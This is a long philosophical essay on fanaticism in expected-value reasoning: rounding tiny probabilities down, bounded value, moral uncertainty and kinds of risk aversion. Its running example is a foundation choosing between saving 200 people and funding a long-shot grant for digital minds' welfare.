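The best-known objection is that rounding down ignores outcomes that matter. The philosopher Richard Chappell imagines that a killer asteroid is approaching and that everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million. A billion actions, each moderately burdensome, could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion. In Kosonen's version, people can fire missiles at the asteroid. If a billion missiles each have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is about 63%. If eight billion people are in danger, even a single missile would save eight lives in expectation. But each person rounds their own missile's chance of hitting down to zero and sees only the burden of firing it, so nobody fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

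Rounding down also gives no guidance about choices below the threshold. Suppose someone can have one of two missile launchers for free, one with a one-in-a-billion chance of success and the other with half that. They should obviously take the better one, but both chances round to zero. If they use the real probabilities to break the tie, it is hard to explain why the same probabilities shouldn't also help them decide whether to fire at all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who has excluded a possibility is similarly indifferent to whether it would be bad or much worse.

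Another objection is that rounding down seems to make the rules of rational choice change abruptly. Other things being equal, people prefer a 50% chance of success to a 49% chance, and a 1-in-100,000 chance to a 1-in-200,000 chance. Someone who rounds down follows this principle only until the probability reaches the threshold, and so must refuse one of the devil's deals from the previous section. Clatterbuck considers the reply that physics also works differently at very small scales. But physicists can explain that difference, and nobody has a comparable explanation of why one-in-a-billion chances should follow different rules.

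The threshold also looks arbitrary. Monton accepts that it varies between people, within reason, and derives his own from what he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A donor could likewise derive a threshold from which long-shot charities they would fund, but it could not then help them decide which of those charities to fund.

Smith tries to justify some threshold by comparing decisions to carpentry. A plan may call for a board 10.5 centimetres wide and allow an error of two millimetres, because the building will be just as good. He argues that decision theory also guides a practical activity, so it too must allow small errors. But a carpenter can explain why two millimetres makes no difference to the building, whereas in the asteroid case the supposedly harmless error leads to extinction.

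### Known chances and invented ones

Chappell himself thinks people may ignore Pascal's mugger. Each missile has a known chance of deflecting the asteroid, so firing it definitely lowers the probability of extinction slightly. Paying the mugger has no such definite effect. Pascal made up his figure of 10^-16 to express how strongly he doubts the mugger's story, and didn't base it on a record of how often muggers turn out to have magical powers.

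Clatterbuck defends rounding a small probability down to zero when it is amorphous, meaning that a person's evidence cannot pin it down. She leaves open whether anyone may ignore a small chance that they know precisely. Someone who measures a board with a ruler marked only in centimetres can't tell whether it is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide. Similarly, forecasters may be able to tell a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. On her view, a person whose evidence can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from zero may treat it as zero.

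Monton uses a second mugger to show that a decision can depend on a probability too small to judge. Suppose you give a one-in-a-billion chance to a mugger's promise to repay your dollar with a billion. If you keep the dollar, another mugger might offer you two billion for it. You should then pay the first mugger only if the chance of meeting a generous second one is below one in two billion, and nobody can judge whether it is. The digital minds grant raises the same difficulty, because a tiny change in its chance of doing harm can decide whether it is worth making or worth preventing.

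This defence answers some of the objections better than a fixed threshold does. The limits of the evidence determine roughly where rounding starts. The rules of rational choice stay the same, although people can't apply them to probabilities below some level. The defence also doesn't imply that anyone should ignore the asteroid when the missiles' chances are known. Like the Bayesian adjustment discussed earlier, it reduces the influence of extreme possibilities for which there is little evidence.

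But suppose the missile's chance of success is uncertain, anywhere from zero to one in 900 million. Rounding it down to zero still seems reckless. Clatterbuck replies that people may choose which probability in the range to act on, and should choose a high one here because wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than letting everyone die. That is sensible, but it makes the decision depend on the stakes as well as the evidence. A supporter of digital minds work could use the same reasoning, since wasting a grant is a much smaller mistake than leaving 10^20 minds in misery.

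Clatterbuck thinks rounding down is easier to defend when mistakes in either direction could be serious. For example, terrorists might steal the uncertain missile and use it to steer the asteroid towards Earth. In this respect, the digital minds grant is more like that missile than the reliable one, because early advocacy could cause a backlash. A narrower project with little risk of backfiring would be harder to dismiss.

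She also admits that her account doesn't remove all the arbitrariness, because people still have to decide how uncertain a probability must be before they may ignore it. The account might also permit too much. Almost any possibility has zero probability according to some theory that a person can't rule out, so if that were enough, people could ignore nearly anything. Someone who takes biological theories of consciousness seriously could then round a 0.1 credence in machine sentience down to zero, even though 0.1 is far above any plausible threshold.

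Kaczmarek argues instead, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, that people may ignore outlandish possibilities but not merely improbable ones. He compares two strangers who each want his pocket change. One promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. The other is a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would accept only the warlord's. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits everything he believes about the world, while the spell could work only if he were badly wrong about how the world operates.

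Kaczmarek's test doesn't let the foundation ignore digital minds, because the grant's success isn't outlandish. Many experts think computers could be conscious, and a small group doesn't need magic to influence how a later society treats its members. Clatterbuck's test does let the foundation ignore the chance of success, because its probability is amorphous. Weather records give at least a rough idea of how often it snows in Los Angeles, but no records show how often a grant changes the treatment of minds centuries later.

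The two ways of rounding down also treat the million grants differently. With a fixed threshold of one in a billion, a chance of 10^-6 is large enough to count. But that figure is an invented 10^-12 multiplied by a million, so the evidence for it is no better, and Clatterbuck's account would still let donors ignore it if they had no idea whether the grants would do more good than harm. If the foundation knew that its single grant had exactly a 10^-12 chance of success, a fixed threshold would exclude the grant, but Clatterbuck's account would give no reason to.

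### One grant or a million

Anyone who uses a fixed threshold has to decide what to apply it to. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* points out that a seatbelt is very unlikely to save a driver's life on any one trip, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. It therefore suggests treating the choice to wear a seatbelt as part of a general commitment. Monton and Smith likewise think a person should judge together all the similar choices they make over a lifetime. Otherwise someone could divide a drive into inches, find that the chance of a crash in each inch is negligible, and never wear a seatbelt.

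The people with the missiles face a harder problem, because each of them makes only one choice. Kosonen argues that anyone who rounds small probabilities down to zero must also consider what others could do, and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of success. One possible reason is that groups can have duties, which each member should help fulfil. Another comes from evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If similar people tend to choose alike, one person's decision to fire is evidence that many others will fire too.

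This raises the question of whose choices to consider together. Kosonen imagines many planets, each threatened by its own asteroid and equipped with a single launcher that will almost certainly miss. If every planet fires, at least one will probably survive, so it is better that they all fire. But if we consider all their choices together, whether we should fire depends on whether strangers in distant galaxies face the same choice. If each planet considers only its own choice, they may all decide not to fire, and then every planet will be destroyed.

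Ten thousand grants like the foundation's would be enough to raise the chance of helping anyone to one in a billion. The foundation could count all the grants it will ever make, all the grants in the field, or every long shot that any donor funds. Kosonen notes that it is also unclear whether the other donors have to act or only have to face a similar choice. This matters in such a young field because most of the million grants would have to come from donors who may never exist.

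Adding up the chances is legitimate only if the grants can succeed independently. When one missile misses, the others have the same chance of hitting as before. Pascal's mugger is different because every payment to him depends on the same fact, whether he has magical powers. Kosonen points out that even if a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) paid him, the chance that any of them would get their reward would still be tiny.

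Digital minds work has something in common with both cases. If digital systems can't feel anything, every grant fails. But this shared doubt only limits the chance that the work helps anyone to 10%, far above the threshold. Shared doubt about influence could matter much more. Suppose there is a one-in-ten-billion chance that anything people do now could affect how digital minds fare in the far future, and that if it can, each grant has a 1-in-100 chance of succeeding. A single grant again has a 10^-12 chance of influence. But a million grants would have a chance of only about 10^-10, because they would all fail if influence is impossible. With a threshold of one in a billion, the foundation should then ignore the whole field.

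The earlier figure of 10^-6 for a million grants assumed instead that the field has a reasonable chance of success and that each grant supplies a very small share of that chance. So the foundation needs to know why its own chance is small. The grant is like a missile if the foundation contributes little to a promising effort, but more like paying the mugger if the whole effort probably can't work.

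### Rounding down and the far future

Kosonen concludes that rounding very small probabilities down to zero doesn't undermine longtermism. Her main example is a donor who could save about 2.5 lives by giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation. Using rough estimates by other philosophers, she supposes that the same money spent on AI safety would reduce the chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction by one in ten billion. Spending it on AI safety would then do more good in expectation if the expected number of people in the far future is above 25 billion.

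Critics might say that the future is this large only if it includes unlikely developments such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen replies that humans on Earth are enough. If 11 billion people at a time live for 80 years each, and humanity lasts another 87,000 years, there will be about 12 trillion more lives. The money would then save about 1,200 lives in expectation. Some other projects need a longer future. Asteroid detection would beat malaria prevention only if humanity lasted about 600 million years, because the remaining risk from asteroids is so small.

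The donor's one-in-ten-billion chance of making a difference is still below a threshold of one in a billion. Kosonen answers with a dilemma. If people should judge their choices together, AI safety work clears the threshold, because on her figures $1 billion would reduce the risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If they should judge each choice separately, rounding down implies that nobody should fire at the asteroid, which makes it too implausible to be an objection to anything.

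The size of the future supports work on digital minds less strongly than work on preventing extinction, because a future without digital minds would still contain trillions of humans to protect from extinction but nobody for digital minds work to help. Still, rounding small probabilities down to zero is unlikely to exclude digital minds altogether. Kosonen thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that they will never exist, and even a 1% credence in a population of 10^58 is ten million times higher than a threshold of one in a billion.

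Her dilemma applies to digital minds work only if the field as a whole has a non-negligible chance of success. For AI safety, she can at least cite surveys in which experts estimate the risk. For digital minds, the invented steps in the earlier section put the field's chance of making a lasting difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion. At the upper end, collective judgement favours the work. At the lower end, a credence of 0.1 in sentience reduces the chance of helping anyone to one in ten billion. Someone who ignores chances below one in a billion could then ignore the entire field without making the mistake of the people who let the asteroid hit.

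## Does a limit on how much value can add up remove the problem?

A limit on value rules out fanaticism, but the foundation may still have a reason to make the digital minds grant. Whether it does depends on how many good lives there can be before further ones start to count for much less, and nobody knows that number. Someone who isn't sure there is a limit may end up gambling as if there were none.

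### How a ceiling blocks the gamble

Bounded value changes the payoffs in an expected value calculation, rather than the probabilities, as rounding down does. On this view, value approaches a ceiling, so more lives eventually add almost no value.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that anyone who accepts expected value theory can avoid fanaticism if, and only if, they accept a ceiling on value. Without a ceiling, some payoff is always large enough to justify a gamble, however small its probability. With a ceiling M, a gamble with probability p is never worth more than p × M, so any sure benefit above that is better, whatever the mugger promises. If there is also a floor on how bad things can be, every expected value is finite, and the undefined expectations that Wilkinson derived for the far future can't arise.

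A simple formula shows what this does to the foundation's choice:

U(n) = n/(n + K)

Here n is the number of lives that a choice saves or makes good, starting from zero. The ceiling on value is 1, and K is the number of lives at which value reaches half the ceiling. Well below K, each extra life adds about 1/K, so value grows almost in proportion to the number of lives, but well above K it hardly grows. The gamble's score is U(10^20) multiplied by its probability of success, 10^-13.

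| K | 200 lives for certain | 10^-13 chance of 10^20 lives | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^-10 | about 10^-13 | sure grant, by a factor of 2,000 |
| 10^16 | 2 × 10^-14 | about 10^-13 | digital minds grant, by a factor of 5 |

The two options tie when K is about 2 × 10^15. Raising the digital population from 10^20 to 10^58 would change neither verdict, because the value of 10^20 lives is already close to the ceiling. So the foundation now needs to know K rather than the number of future digital minds. Discoveries about stars or computers can't reveal K, because it depends on a judgment about what matters.

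A lower K rules out more gambles, but it also distorts familiar choices. To prefer the 200 lives to a one-in-a-million chance of helping any number of minds, the foundation would need a K below 2 × 10^8. Saving all eight billion people alive today would then be at most 17% better than saving one billion of them.

### One life and many lives

Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require a ceiling on utility. But utility there represents an agent's preferences, including their attitude to risk, and it is fairly easy to believe that one person's preferences level off. Pascal might want a long and happy life but care less and less about each further trillion years. If he values n happy days at n/(n + K), and his wallet is worth one happy day to him, he should keep it however many days the mugger offers, as long as K is below 10^16 days, or about 27 trillion years.

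A ceiling on the moral value of a whole population is harder to believe in. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) endorses Bradley Monton's argument that one can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that the well-being of each new orphan matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. A newly created mind can still benefit from life, even if someone who has lived for a trillion years may have had enough of it.

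A defender could accept that every life adds equally to the total and cap only the utility assigned to that total when making decisions. Kosonen shows that this combination sometimes favours a prospect that is worse for some people and better for nobody. Suppose a coin toss will settle whether 10^20 happy minds come to exist. A woman can take a bet that gives her three extra happy days if they do and takes away one if they don't. The bet is good for her on average and affects nobody else. But if the minds exist, utility is already near its ceiling and her three days add almost nothing to it, so she should refuse the bet under this theory.

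### What else a ceiling costs

If K is 10^12, the difference in value between 10^20 happy lives and 10^58 is about 10^-8, the same as the value of the first 10,000 lives. The theory therefore implies that the two populations are almost equally good, and that 10^20 happy lives for certain are better than a 99.99999% chance of 10^58.

In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, one option gives you 10^10 years of happy life if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives you 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years come close enough to the limit on value, the first option is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

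How much good the foundation can do also depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, and therefore on what happens in distant galaxies, as in the earlier example. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that someone faked the records of its happy past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine, which is almost certain. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are fake. Bounded theories are designed to resist long shots, but they may favour this one, because a world with a genuinely happy past is so near the ceiling that further benefits hardly count.

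A limit on value is hardest to defend for suffering. Another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because there have been many before it, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Kosonen compares two coin tosses. The first leads to either a large number of unhappy lives or a lollipop for one person. The second leads to either a far larger number of unhappy lives or lollipops for two people. With such a limit, if the smaller number of unhappy lives is already close to it, the second toss is better, because the extra lollipop adds more value than the extra unhappy lives take away.

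This matters for digital minds because much of the work aims to prevent suffering. Someone might accept a ceiling on happiness but no floor on suffering. If the 10^20 minds would suffer without the foundation's help, the grant still spares ten million of them in expectation, and the ceiling on happiness is no reason to refuse it.

Defenders of a limit can reply that the alternatives are no better. Beckstead and Thomas grant that bounded theories avoid the paradoxes of the St Petersburg gamble and the obsession with infinite payoffs. Kosonen notes that each of the standard axioms is supported by a money-pump argument, so someone who violates one to avoid a limit may accept a series of trades that ends in a sure loss. Defenders can also say that nobody has reliable intuitions about the difference between 10^20 and 10^58 lives. But fanatics say much the same about tiny chances of vast payoffs,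 so this reply favours neither side.

### When the rest of the world counts

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), Tarsney and Thomas show that many theories that seem insensitive to the number of people at stake become sensitive to it if enough other people exist. An additive theory treats the value of a world as a sum to which each life contributes independently of the others. Total utilitarianism is additive, but average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, is not. Variable-value theories, which fall between the two, multiply average welfare by a number that grows with the population but levels off, so extra lives matter a lot in a small world and little in a large one. The formula n/(n + K) gives the value of a world under one such theory when every life has a welfare of 1.

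Suppose a background population of size Z, with average welfare c, will exist whatever anyone does. Adding n people with welfare w changes the average by n(w − c)/(Z + n). When Z is much larger than n, this change is almost exactly proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then ranks options as an additive theory would, with each new life counting for its welfare minus c. Variable-value theories give the same ranking, because the multiplier they apply to average welfare has levelled off in a population that large.

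Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several egalitarian theories, which come to resemble prioritarianism, an additive theory that gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The main exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. In a large world, this theory gives the worse off absolute priority. Adding one excellent life can then make things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

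The actual background is large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 10^11 humans have ever lived, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, and at least 5 × 10^20 vertebrates have lived in the past 500 million years. They think the average welfare of small wild animals is probably close to zero, since most die young. If that average is exactly zero, the background affects the foundation's choice only by adding its size to K. The next table keeps K at 10^12, the value at which the sure grant won by a factor of 2,000.

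| Background lives | Effective number | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | sure grant, by 2,000 |
| Past humans | 10^11 | sure grant, by 1,800 |
| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10^13 | sure grant, by 180 |
| Past mammals, each counted as 1/50 of a human | 10^16 | digital minds grant, by 5 |
| Past mammals, counted in full | 6.6 × 10^17 | digital minds grant, by 330 |
| Past vertebrates, counted in full | 5 × 10^20 | digital minds grant, by 42,000 |

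When all past vertebrates are included, the digital minds grant wins by nearly as large a factor as it did with no ceiling, which was 50,000. The two weighted figures come from Tarsney and Thomas's discussion of the objection that simple animals should count for less. They reply that weighting animals differently seems to conflict with impartiality, and that any plausible weights leave a background far larger than the present human population. The second point is true, but a background of 10^13 isn't large enough to change the foundation's decision. On this theory, the choice between saving 200 people and helping digital minds depends on how much simple prehistoric animals count.

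The table treats the digital minds as extra lives, but the grant is meant to improve lives that may exist anyway. If 10^20 sentient minds are certain to exist, treating them well raises average welfare 5 × 10^17 times as much as saving 200 people does, the same ratio as for total welfare. The size of the background population matters to the foundation because there is a 90% chance that the digital systems aren't sentient. If they aren't, they don't count as part of the population, and the 200 people make up a much larger share of it.

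Someone could try to keep the ceiling effective by ignoring everyone outside their causal influence, including all past animals. Tarsney and Thomas object that the goal would then no longer be to improve the world as a whole. People who accept the same theory but live at different times could also work against each other, because each would ignore a different part of history. Tarsney and Thomas add that our choices will probably have little effect on how many wild animals live at each level of welfare over the next century, so at least 10^12 future mammals belong to the background anyway. But that number is also too small to reverse the foundation's verdict.

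In their worked example about human extinction, ten billion people live now with an average welfare of 1, and there is a 50% risk of losing a future of 10^17 people with an average welfare of 2. With no background population, average utilitarianism implies that the present generation should give up 2% of its welfare only if that cuts the risk by at least one percentage point. With 10^13 background lives at an average welfare of zero, a cut of one in 200,000 would be enough. With 10^20, one in a billion would be enough, the same as under the additive theory. They can't give a general figure for how large the background has to be for variable-value theories, since that depends on how quickly the multiplier levels off. In an earlier draft with the same title, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) extended the conclusion about extinction to those theories only tentatively.

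These theorems don't cover a ceiling on total welfare, where the result depends on the shape of the utility curve. If utility is T/(T + K), with T the total welfare in the world, then 10^17 happy lives elsewhere again act like a larger K, and the digital minds grant is better by a factor of 50. If utility is 1 − e^(−T/K), those lives shrink the value of both grants in the same proportion, and the sure grant is still better. Both curves have the same ceiling, and it is hard to see what could justify choosing one over the other.

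### If the ceiling itself is uncertain

The foundation might think a ceiling is likely without being certain. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who weights moral theories by credence must act recklessly if they have any credence in recklessness. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend this kind of weighting, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose the foundation has a 99% credence in the bounded theory with K = 10^12, leaving out background lives, and a 1% credence in a theory without a ceiling. Both theories are scaled so that a single life counts as 1. The sure grant then scores 200 on both theories. The gamble scores 0.1 on the bounded theory and ten million on the unbounded one, so its weighted score is about 100,000, or 500 times that of the sure grant. The gamble wins even though the foundation is 99% confident in a theory that strongly favours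 the sure grant, and it would win with any credence in the unbounded theory above one in 50,000.

Beckstead and Thomas's argument doesn't depend on the common scale, which is open to dispute. They assume that the agent and every theory it takes seriously maximise expected utility, and that the agent prefers one option to another if at least one of the theories ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with every weight above zero. If any theory's utility has no upper limit, the sum has none either. A different scale might give the unbounded theory so little weight that the foundation could refuse this grant, but it would still have to accept one with a large enough payoff.

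*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person in the right-hand room will certainly die without help, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a duty-based theory that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. Weighted by credence, the scores total −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, even though the theory it considers 99% likely favours the left.

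Szabo and colleagues suggest replacing the average with the median, or discarding the most extreme scores before averaging. Either method could let the foundation make the sure grant, since it has only 1% credence in the theory without a ceiling. But using the median would also mean ignoring a theory with 49% of the credence, however high the stakes were under that theory. Discarding extreme scores requires deciding how many to discard, and that decision is as hard to justify as a threshold for rounding down.

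Baker doubts that solutions from ordinary decision theory can simply carry over. Requiring every moral theory to have a ceiling on value doesn't help, because some credible theories have none. One could instead put a ceiling on the scores that options get under each theory. In one of Baker's examples, two options score 10 and 5 under a moderate theory with a credence of 0.99999, and 5 and 1,000,000 under a fanatical theory. The second option wins, with an expected score of about 15 against 10. Applying a curve that levels off at 100 to the scores reduces the second option's expected score to about 5, so the first option wins.

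But the same curve can remove real differences in what is at stake. Suppose one theory, with a credence of 0.49, favours an option by 100,000 points, and another, with a credence of 0.51, favours the alternative by 10,000. The curve reduces both advantages to 100, and the alternative wins by 51 to 49. The foundation might also be unsure whether to apply such a curve. If it also used expected value to settle that question, the view that there should be no curve could dominate in the same way.

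Statistical normalisation rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same variance across the available options. Theories held with equal credence then have equal influence, whatever they imply about the stakes. With only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence, so the foundation would make the sure grant. Baker objects that normalisation ignores differences in stakes even when they should matter. He imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what people owe to the poor and Dudeism, a mock religion that recommends taking it easy. With equal credence in both, this person should surely put far more effort into helping the poor than into leisure, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence.

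Other approaches don't calculate an expected value across theories. One is to follow the theory one finds most credible, which for the foundation means making the sure grant. Some philosophers hold that people should do what the true moral theory requires, even if they don't know which theory that is. This avoids fanaticism about moral theories, but the foundation couldn't use it to decide. A third approach is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. With 1% of the seats, the delegates for unbounded value couldn't outvote the rest, but they might trade their votes on everything else for a small grant to digital minds work.

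## How do attitudes to risk change the ranking?

Someone who puts no ceiling on value and counts every probability, however small, might still refuse the digital minds grant because it is so risky. But the effect of disliking risk depends on which risk the person dislikes. Worry about the worst outcome can strengthen the case for the grant, worry about achieving nothing weakens it, and worry about relying on probabilities that nobody knows often favours doing research first.

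Clatterbuck's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, distinguishes between attitudes to risk in order to compare helping humans with helping animals that may feel nothing. Clatterbuck and Fischer address the same subject in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024), published in the journal *Ethics*. Żuradzki, commenting on Jonathan Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience*, asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies.

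### Caution about the worst case

In Clatterbuck's example, a donor can help 100 million farmed shrimp or 1,000 humans at a similar cost. Each shrimp's life has a value of −0.01, which the donor could raise to 0. Each human's life has a value of 10, which the donor could raise to 50. The humans are certainly sentient, and the credence that shrimp are sentient is 0.1. If the shrimp are sentient, their lives have a total value of −1,000,000 without the donor's help.

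The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule for people who care most about how bad things could get. The rule starts from the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. In her working example, the weight is the square of the probability. Take a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. Its expected value is $50. Under Buchak's rule, the player starts from −$100 and has a 0.5 chance of doing $300 better. The bet is therefore worth −100 + 0.25 × 300, or −$25, so the player should refuse it.

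Applied to the shrimp and the humans, the rule gives these totals:

| Action | Expected value | Value under Buchak's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Help humans | −50,000 | −140,000 |

If the donor helps the humans, the worst outcome is that the shrimp are sentient and still suffering, for a total of −950,000. There is a 0.9 chance that the total is 1,000,000 higher. Under the rule, 0.9 is squared to give 0.81, so helping the humans has a value of −950,000 + 810,000 = −140,000. This has the same effect as raising the chance that the shrimp are suffering from 10% to 19%. Helping the shrimp removes that danger, so the value of helping them doesn't change, and its lead over helping the humans grows from 60,000 to 150,000.

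The same attitude motivates much of the work on AI welfare, which McClelland traces to a precautionary principle. But squaring the probability of avoiding a bad outcome can at most double that outcome's weight. A 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster counts as about 2 in 1,000, so this form of caution can't justify a project whose expected value is thousands of times too low.

### Preventing misery and creating happiness

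The effect of Buchak's rule depends on whether the foundation's grant would prevent suffering or create happiness. Suppose that 10^20 digital systems will exist whatever the foundation does, with a 0.1 credence that they are sentient. If they are, they will be miserable unless the grant succeeds, and each miserable life is as bad as a saved life is good. The grant lowers the chance of this disaster by 10^-13. Under expected value theory, this reduction is worth as much as saving ten million lives. Under Buchak's rule, it is worth as much as saving 18 million, so the grant is worth 90,000 times as much as saving 200 people, rather than 50,000 times.

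If the minds would be happy but will exist only if the grant succeeds, the worst outcome is that nothing happens, and there is a 10^-13 chance of an outcome better by 10^20 lives. Squaring that chance gives 10^-26, so the grant is worth a millionth of a life. The sure grant is worth 200 million times as much.

This reversal happens only if the chance of the happy future would be below about 1 in 100,000 without the grant. If that chance is already 5%, then raising it by 10^-13 is worth a million lives under Buchak's rule, which is a tenth of the expected value but still far more than 200.

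Caution matters more when the new minds might be miserable. A project might create a vast population with a 70% chance that all its members are happy and a 30% chance that they are all as miserable as they would otherwise have been happy. Its expected value is large and positive, but it fails under Buchak's rule, which requires the chance of happiness to exceed about 71%. A person could therefore use the rule both to support work against digital suffering and to oppose creating digital minds at all.

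In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to human survival. He argues that if longtermists are right about what is valuable, they should use a decision theory that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Such theories don't recommend the usual longtermist projects, and sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermists' ethics, but doesn't take a side himself.

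One argument for caution on behalf of others is that we should defer to their attitudes to risk, or assume they are cautious if we don't know. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues instead that people choosing for others should set risk aversion aside and maximise expected welfare. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects that deference no longer works when our choice also determines who will exist. *Risk, non-identity, and extinction* (2024) makes a similar objection, and adds that we shouldn't hasten extinction even if a good deal of risk aversion is justified. Deference seems especially unhelpful with digital minds, because their designers could decide how cautious to make them.

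It may also be unclear which outcome is worst. Clatterbuck warns, following Schwitzgebel, that giving moral consideration to AIs that feel nothing could be catastrophic, whereas giving it to shrimp that feel nothing would only waste money. Someone who most feared losing control of AI might therefore oppose protecting AIs.

### The fear of achieving nothing

Clatterbuck imagines a philanthropist, Jane, who moves millions of dollars from malnourished children to farmed insects. Jane thinks there is a 1% chance that the insects are sentient, but there are so many of them that helping them has the higher expected value. A critic might object that she has almost certainly wasted the money. This critic has difference-making risk aversion, which is an aversion to risk in how much difference Jane's money makes, rather than in how good or bad the world turns out to be.

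Clatterbuck applies Buchak's rule to the change that an action produces, compared with doing nothing. Helping the shrimp improves the world by a million units if they are sentient and by nothing otherwise. At a credence of 0.1 that they are sentient, the expected improvement is 100,000 units, but the rule squares the credence, which reduces the figure to 10,000. Helping the humans adds 40,000 units for certain, so it now ranks first.

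Clatterbuck thinks it would be arbitrary, and look like bias, to get the same ranking by counting a unit of human welfare about three times as much as a unit of shrimp welfare. Difference-making risk aversion doesn't require such weights, and a donor who is risk-averse in this way would give shrimp more priority if evidence made it more likely that they are sentient. Helping shrimp ranks above helping humans once the donor's credence in shrimp sentience reaches 0.2, compared with 0.04 under expected value theory. Rethink Priorities' rough estimate is about 0.43, so even a risk-averse donor might choose the shrimp.

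The attitude also doesn't always favour humans over animals. Clatterbuck adds an option that raises the lives of a million chickens from −1 to 1, with a 0.9 credence that they are sentient. The expected difference is 1.8 million. In her table this falls to 810,000, though multiplying the full difference of 2 million by 0.9 squared gives 1.62 million. Both figures are far above 40,000.

The foundation's grant does much worse than the shrimp because its chance of making a difference is 10^-13. Squaring that chance gives 10^-26, and multiplying by 10^20 lives gives 10^-6, compared with 200 for the sure grant. Whether the foundation's grant would prevent misery or create happiness no longer matters, because the calculation leaves out how the world would have gone without the grant.

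The near-term case fares less badly. With a billion digital minds and a credence of 0.1, expected value theory required a two-in-a-million chance of influence to match saving 200 people. The squared rule requires a chance of about 1 in 220. A donor might believe that a campaign to change one company's policy has that chance of success, but would hardly believe it of a paper meant to influence the next million years.

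Squaring doesn't eliminate fanaticism, however. The digital minds grant would win again with a population above 2 × 10^28, and with 10^58 minds it would be worth 10^32 lives. Pascal's mugger could still succeed by promising more. To refuse every such offer, the donor would need a stronger rule, such as one that ignores small chances of making a difference altogether.

The result also depends on what counts as making a difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* raises this question about catastrophes. A project might make a difference only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or it might only need to make one less likely. If raising the probability of good treatment is enough, then the foundation makes a difference whenever the minds are sentient. A 10^-12 improvement in the prospects of 10^20 minds is worth 100 million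 lives, and the foundation has a 0.1 chance of providing it. Squaring only that 0.1 leaves a million lives, so the digital minds grant wins by a factor of 5,000. But this reading leaves out much of the critic's original concern, because the foundation's money would still almost certainly change nothing that anyone could feel.

### Making a difference and making the world better

Wanting to make a bigger difference oneself can conflict with wanting a better outcome overall. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon always prefers to make a bigger difference, he should hope for the severe landslide.

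Jon's hope does no harm, because he can't choose how bad the landslide is. Difference-making risk aversion can affect what people actually do. Greaves and colleagues describe a coin toss in which the world will be better if the coin lands heads, and a donor can add to its value in one of two ways. With one of their figures filled in for illustration, the totals are:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
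| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 |

Option A adds 10 whatever happens. Option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, which is worth 5.5 under the squared rule, so the donor picks A. But A leaves the world with an equal chance of 20 or 10, and B with an equal chance of 22 or 10, so anyone who cared only about the world would choose B. B does well because it helps when things would otherwise be worst, which is also the main attraction of work against digital suffering. A donor who considers only the difference they make ignores this advantage.

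A group whose members each follow the squared rule can do even worse. In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two people but does harm equivalent to half a life. The risky one has an equal chance of saving four people or nobody, and whenever Rio's fails, Renzo's succeeds. Under the squared rule, the safe project is worth 1.5 and the risky one 1, so both choose the safe project and together do three lives' worth of good. If both had chosen the risky one, they would have been certain to save four people.

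Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences can't come from pure benevolence. They suspect that people who hold them want their own lives to be meaningful. That wish is understandable, but they doubt it makes sense to seek meaning in benevolence while acting in ways that conflict with it.

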